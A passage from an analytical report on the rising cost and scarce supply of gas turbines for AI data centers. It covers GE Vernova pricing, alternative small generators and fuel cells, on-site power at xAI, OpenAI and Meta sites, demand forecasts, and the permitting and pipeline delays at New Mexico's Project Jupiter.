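| Autumn 2025 | Analyst's figure for US orders | $2,500 |

The last figure comes from an analyst on a GE Vernova call. Utility Dive reported that Strazik accepted it as "a practical illustration of where the market is today" but disagreed that prices had peaked. The figure is plausible only as the cost of a whole plant, since it is more than three times what GE Vernova's equipment would cost at Brown 12.

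These estimates do not cover exactly the same costs. The 2023 figure is for a generic plant and leaves out interest during construction, while a utility's estimate is for a particular site and may include financing and a reserve for overruns. Entergy can also share some costs among its three plants. But these differences are too small to explain most of the increase. John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra Energy, also reported a large increase. He said in 2025 that a gas plant like the one his company finished in 2022 for $785 per kilowatt would now cost $2,400. NextEra is also a leading builder of wind and solar farms, so it has some interest in stressing the cost of gas.

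The turbine accounts for only part of the rise. Brown 12 costs about $1,220 per kilowatt more than the 2023 estimate. If GE Vernova's equipment makes up the usual third of the plant's cost, it comes to roughly $710 per kilowatt. If it was also a third of the cost in 2023, it accounts for about a third of the increase. Even if it had been free in 2023, it would account for less than 60 percent. The rest comes from construction labor, transformers and other electrical equipment, the boiler, financing, and builders who charge more because they have plenty of other work.

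Turbine prices have kept rising. In October 2026 Strazik said that GE Vernova's 2026 gas orders would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. According to Ehsan, third-quarter prices were more than 20 percent higher than in the fourth quarter of 2025. Together, these figures imply that prices were already well above their 2025 average by the end of that year.

The mix of products also changed, so a customer ordering the same turbine a year later would not necessarily pay 50 percent more. Aeroderivatives cost more per kilowatt than heavy-duty turbines, and GE Vernova sold more of them in 2026. More of the year's orders also included steam turbines and other combined-cycle equipment, which add to the price but not to the gigawatts the company counts. GE Vernova expects the mix to lower the price per kilowatt in the fourth quarter, as more reservations become orders for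 countries with 50-hertz grids. Strazik considers the full-year comparison more reliable than any single quarter, though the changing mix still affects it.

If the whole 50 percent were a true price increase, GE Vernova's part of a plant like Brown 12 would go from about $710 to $1,070 per kilowatt. The plant's total cost would go from $2,140 to about $2,500 per kilowatt, an increase of 17 percent, or about $360 million for a gigawatt of capacity. Even at SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of computing revenue, an AI company would take in that much revenue in less than two weeks.

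In GE Vernova's customer figures, the data center share was about 20 percent in October 2026, the same as in July, so they do not yet show rising prices moving turbines from utilities to AI companies. One would expect that shift because a utility has to justify the same $360 million to its regulator and recover it from customers over decades.

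## Whether AI data centers need the large turbines

A developer who cannot wait until 2031 for a heavy-duty turbine can buy smaller machines instead, and many now do. The smaller machines usually burn more fuel for the same output, but they can power a data center of a gigawatt or more, so individual sites can get enough power without large turbines. The industry as a whole might still need large turbines around 2030, because makers of the smaller machines may not be able to supply everything the most ambitious forecasts call for.

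### Smaller machines and fuel cells

Developers are buying fuel cells as well as aeroderivatives, small industrial turbines and piston engines. Nearly all the fuel cells come from the American company Bloom Energy. A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, and the process produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide.

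Pandey and colleagues collected the costs, lead times and installation times for the first four machines below in December 2025. The turbine and engine efficiencies are typical ratings from manufacturers, and the fuel cell efficiency is derived from Pandey and colleagues' estimate of fuel use.

| Machine | Power per unit | All-in cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
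| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 36–41% |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks for small units, up to 10 months for large ones | 42–50% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Shorter than for turbines | Weeks | 49–57% |
| Heavy-duty combined-cycle plant (late 2026) | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $2,100–2,500 | 4–5 years | About 2 years | Above 60% |

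The December figures for small machines are now probably too low. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the first open delivery slots for gas turbines were after 2030, though they did not separate small turbines from large ones. They also estimated that a plant supporting a gigawatt of computing would cost $5 billion. If such a plant needs about 1.6 gigawatts of generators, as one large Texas site does, the cost is roughly $3,000 per kilowatt, which is higher than the older figures. Part of that may pay for batteries and electrical equipment that the older figures leave out.

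Engines are easier to make in large numbers than turbines because they don't need single-crystal blades, the turbine makers' worst bottleneck. An engine's hottest parts run at around 600 to 700 degrees Celsius, so most of it can be ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum. Utilities also buy few engines, which leaves more for data centers. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level.

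Fuel cells are quick to install, but Bloom's production capacity is small compared with the largest orders. The company aimed to be able to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, and the plan for a single campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, calls for 2.45 gigawatts. Fuel cells also make poor backup generators. On a July 2026 podcast from Latitude Media, which Bloom sponsors, SemiAnalysis's Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros said they take two days to go from cold to full output. A data center that later connects to the grid would therefore have to move them or keep running them.

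Some newcomers make turbines from aircraft engines. ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from Boeing 747s. Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, has sold 1.2 gigawatts of a new 42-megawatt turbine to the data center developer Crusoe. Boom was still testing the engine at the end of 2025 and planned to make only 200 megawatts in 2027, so Boom will not relieve the shortage soon.

### Spare machines for a 200-megawatt site

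The need for spares favors small machines at an isolated site. Alongside their fleet of nine aeroderivatives, Pandey and colleagues outline a fleet of engines for the same 200-megawatt demand:

| Fleet | Total capacity | Normal operation | Capacity as a multiple of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 engines of 11 MW | 286 MW | 23 run at about 80% load, 3 in reserve | 1.4 |
| 9 aeroderivatives of 30 MW | 270 MW | 7 run at about 95% load, 2 in reserve | 1.35 |
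| 2 heavy-duty turbines of 400 MW | 800 MW | 1 runs at 50% load, 1 in reserve | 4 |

The last row extends their example to large turbines. If one engine fails, the other 22 go from about 80 to 83 percent load, with little effect on the site. If the running heavy-duty turbine fails, the site loses all power until the second one starts, unless batteries or other generators fill the gap.

The large turbine would also have trouble keeping its emissions low. Holbrook and colleagues explain that modern turbines do so only above about half load. AI training makes power use swing sharply, so a 400-megawatt turbine supplying 200 megawatts would repeatedly drop below half load.

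Large turbines make more sense at a bigger site. A campus that needs 2,000 megawatts could run five and keep two spares, for a total of 2,800 megawatts, or 1.4 times its demand. That is the same ratio as for the small engines. One failure would still remove a fifth of the supply at once, but the owner would no longer have to buy four times as much capacity as the site uses.

### Three data centers with their own small machines

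xAI showed how quickly small machines could power a large site. At Colossus 1 in Memphis it rented 16-megawatt industrial turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and used 34 truck-mounted engines from another supplier, VoltaGrid. Renting let it skip the factory queue. It began Colossus 2 in March 2025, also in Memphis, but put the power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. By September, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, seven 35-megawatt turbines were running there.

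In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent 41-turbine, 1.2-gigawatt plant at Southaven. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court. xAI also had trouble matching turbines to its chips at Colossus 1, where power use swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company added 150 megawatts of batteries.

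OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, relies on more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they will provide 2.3 gigawatts of generating capacity for 1.4 gigawatts of computing. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and spare engines add another 10 to 17 percent. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating very soon.

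Pandey and colleagues assume that each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 running hours. If all of the roughly 540 engines ran constantly, mechanics would have to do about 45 minor services a week.

The energy company Williams is building two 200-megawatt plants for Meta near Columbus, Ohio, with whatever equipment was available. One, Socrates South, combines 15 industrial turbines of three different models with 15 Caterpillar engines, for a total of 306 megawatts. A mixed fleet is harder to maintain because each model needs its own parts and service schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros said in July 2026 that Meta was still building on-site power in Ohio. In the meantime, it had run new lines from two existing substations to its data center, which would probably have to cut its power use on peak summer days.

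### Why buyers accept costlier power

Delay costs an AI data center far more than the extra fuel burned by a less efficient turbine. A small turbine with 37 percent efficiency burns about 60 percent more gas than a combined-cycle plant with 60 percent efficiency to produce the same electricity. For a gigawatt running all year, at an illustrative gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, the extra fuel costs about $125 million, or about 1 percent of computing revenue on SemiAnalysis's lower estimate. If revenue were a tenth of that estimate, the extra fuel would cost about 10 percent of revenue.

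Lower reliability standards have also made on-site power more affordable. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99 percent availability and have no backup generators, which would cost about $1 million per megawatt. An on-site power plant is much cheaper to build to that standard than to the 99.999 percent that data centers traditionally sought. The savings depend on the customer, since a company selling cloud services to hospitals or banks has less freedom to accept outages than one training its own models.

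### Orders and running plants

The volume of orders is the best evidence that smaller machines can replace large ones. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for behind-the-meter power at AI data centers by September 2026, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter. They found 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier.

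The 75 gigawatts includes some large turbines, so not all of it replaces them. In Wyoming, for example, Google plans to combine 900 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells with more than a gigawatt of Mitsubishi's largest turbines. Most early orders were for turbines, counting all sizes, before buyers shifted toward engines.

A second count supports the broad trend. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 American data centers, with a combined 56 gigawatts, that planned to generate their own power. It identified equipment deals at about two-thirds of them. Gas-burning equipment made up 23 gigawatts, or about three-quarters, of the generation it could identify, which implies a total of about 31 gigawatts identified. Cleanview counts planned data centers while SemiAnalysis counts equipment, so the two totals do not directly confirm each other.

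Cleanview and SemiAnalysis both sell their data, and outsiders cannot check the order list behind the 75-gigawatt figure without paying for SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*. The large named projects are strong evidence of a boom in on-site power, but they do not confirm the total.

Buyers have ordered far more of this equipment than is running. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity to use behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. If other sites oversize their plants as much as Shackelford does, 75 gigawatts of generators would support about 46 gigawatts of computing, so only about 7 percent of the ordered equipment would be in use. Much of the gap is expected, since buyers placed more than 25 percent of the orders in one recent quarter. Still, nobody has yet shown that the industry can install and operate tens of gigawatts of small machines.

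### AI power demand beside turbine supply

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast in June 2026 that US data centers would add 21 gigawatts of power demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. Both figures are single-year additions. The researchers also expected data centers to need more than 50 gigawatts of on-site equipment a year by 2029, which would make little sense if 84 gigawatts were the total for the whole period. In July, Eliahou Ontiveros spoke of about 100 gigawatts "per year being added" by 2030 if current growth continued.

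The table compares that forecast with world turbine output, which could rise from about 55 gigawatts in 2026 to 90 in 2030. The table assumes that 35 percent of this output goes to AI, including turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers. That share is the middle estimate for GE Vernova's order book, and other makers' shares may differ. The 2028 figures assume steady growth between 2026 and 2030.

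| Year | New US data center demand (GW) | World turbine output (GW) | AI's share of turbines (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 | 55 | 19 |
| 2028 | 42 | 70 | 25 |
| 2030 | 84 | 90 | 32 |

If every gas turbine went into a combined-cycle plant, steam turbines would add about 50% to their output, so AI's share in 2030 could support at most about 48 gigawatts. At least 36 gigawatts would then have to come from engines, fuel cells, batteries, renewables and spare capacity on the grid. The gap would be larger in practice, because sites need spare machines and a large turbine that ships in 2030 would not produce power until 2031 or 2032.

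Filling that gap with small machines would be difficult. INNIO targets 10 gigawatts a year, and Bloom and Boom target 2 gigawatts each. That totals 14 gigawatts, some of which will go to other customers or countries. Caterpillar, Wärtsilä, Cummins and others would have to supply most of the rest. They have room to expand, but their plans do not obviously add up to 50 gigawatts a year for American data centers by 2029.

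Older official forecasts imply much less demand. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. If they use half their capacity on average, as the laboratory assumed, that growth would require about 7 to 18 gigawatts of new capacity a year. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency expected American data centers to use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, which would require roughly 9 gigawatts a year on the same assumption. AI's share of turbine output could meet the demand in either forecast, and data centers would have little need for other machines except to get power sooner.

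Those forecasts already look too low for the next year or two. SemiAnalysis tracks data centers building by building, and its figure of 21 gigawatts for 2026 is above even Berkeley Lab's high case. Anthropic alone wanted to go from 1.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros.

The 2030 figure is much less certain. Eliahou Ontiveros put the capital cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion. At that price, adding 84 gigawatts in one year would cost about $4 trillion, and investors might stop paying before turbines ran out.

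### Where large turbines still matter

Smaller machines help data centers that have their own power plants, but most of the industry still uses the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tracked power plants under construction and expect the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of grid gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because they found too few plants at an advanced stage to allow more. Much of the new gas capacity that utilities have ordered uses heavy-duty turbines, so a shortage of those turbines limits how quickly the grid can take on new data centers.

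The podcast's host, the energy investor Shayle Kann, disagreed that generation would be so scarce. He guessed that the grid would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of gas in 2027 or 2028, plus the equivalent of 20 gigawatts from solar and batteries. He thought transmission lines and substations would limit the power supply more than generation would. If he is right, extra turbines would help less than SemiAnalysis's forecast suggests, because the lines and substations could not carry their power to data centers.

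Large turbines also waste less gas. Generating a constant gigawatt with small turbines at 37 percent efficiency releases about 4.3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 3.5 million for engines at 45 percent efficiency and 2.6 million for an efficient combined-cycle plant. An AI company in a hurry may care little about these differences, but they last as long as the machines run, and regulators and neighbors care about them.

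Even xAI, known for its rented turbines, has ordered 1.9 gigawatts of heavy-duty turbines from South Korea's Doosan. A buyer that uses small machines until an efficient plant is ready will still need large turbines later.

### Permits, pipelines, transformers and labor

A developer who finds a generator can still wait years for power. In PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, permitting caused 29 percent of changes to power project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23 percent. The supply-chain figure covers every kind of power plant, so turbines account for only part of it.

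Transformers that connect generators to high-voltage lines now take three to four years to arrive, about as long as SemiAnalysis estimated for turbines in mid-2026. Small generators may avoid the need for some of the largest transformers, but hundreds of them need a lot of medium-voltage switchgear, which data centers also buy for their own electrical systems.

The labor needed depends on the choice of machine. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians who could otherwise be working on the data center. Fuel cells need fewer scarce workers than either, which partly offsets their high price.

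Permits and pipelines can delay a site even after its developer has chosen small turbines, as at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle will use to serve OpenAI. In November 2025 Jupiter's developer applied for air permits for two on-site plants, one of which would have used 54 aeroderivative turbines with a total capacity of about 1,700 megawatts.

The plants' size created a permitting problem. A simple-cycle plant faces a much longer federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant when running constantly. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a plant would reach that threshold at about 260 megawatts. One of Jupiter's plants could have emitted 521 tons a year, so the developer proposed operating limits that would keep it at 248.9 tons.

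State regulators doubted that they could enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limit to 245 tons, but the state received more than 7,000 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to Bloom fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year.

The switch did little to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* that the project was projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as the city of Albuquerque. In October the companies proposed another revision, which would lower permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year, according to *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, a company press release on WebWire.

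The fuel cells also need a gas pipeline. The New Mexico land commissioner has twice refused to let it cross state land, as The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reported. The pipeline's owner has delayed its opening from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, and enough for the full plant only in mid-2028.

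A lawsuit halted Project Jupiter's new permit application in August 2026, but the New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously let the application proceed on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). By then, the hearing had been moved from October 19 to December 7. On November 5, Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that regulators wanted to postpone it again and that the developer had waived its right to a decision by November 23. The same day, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the buildings already standing at the site had no power.
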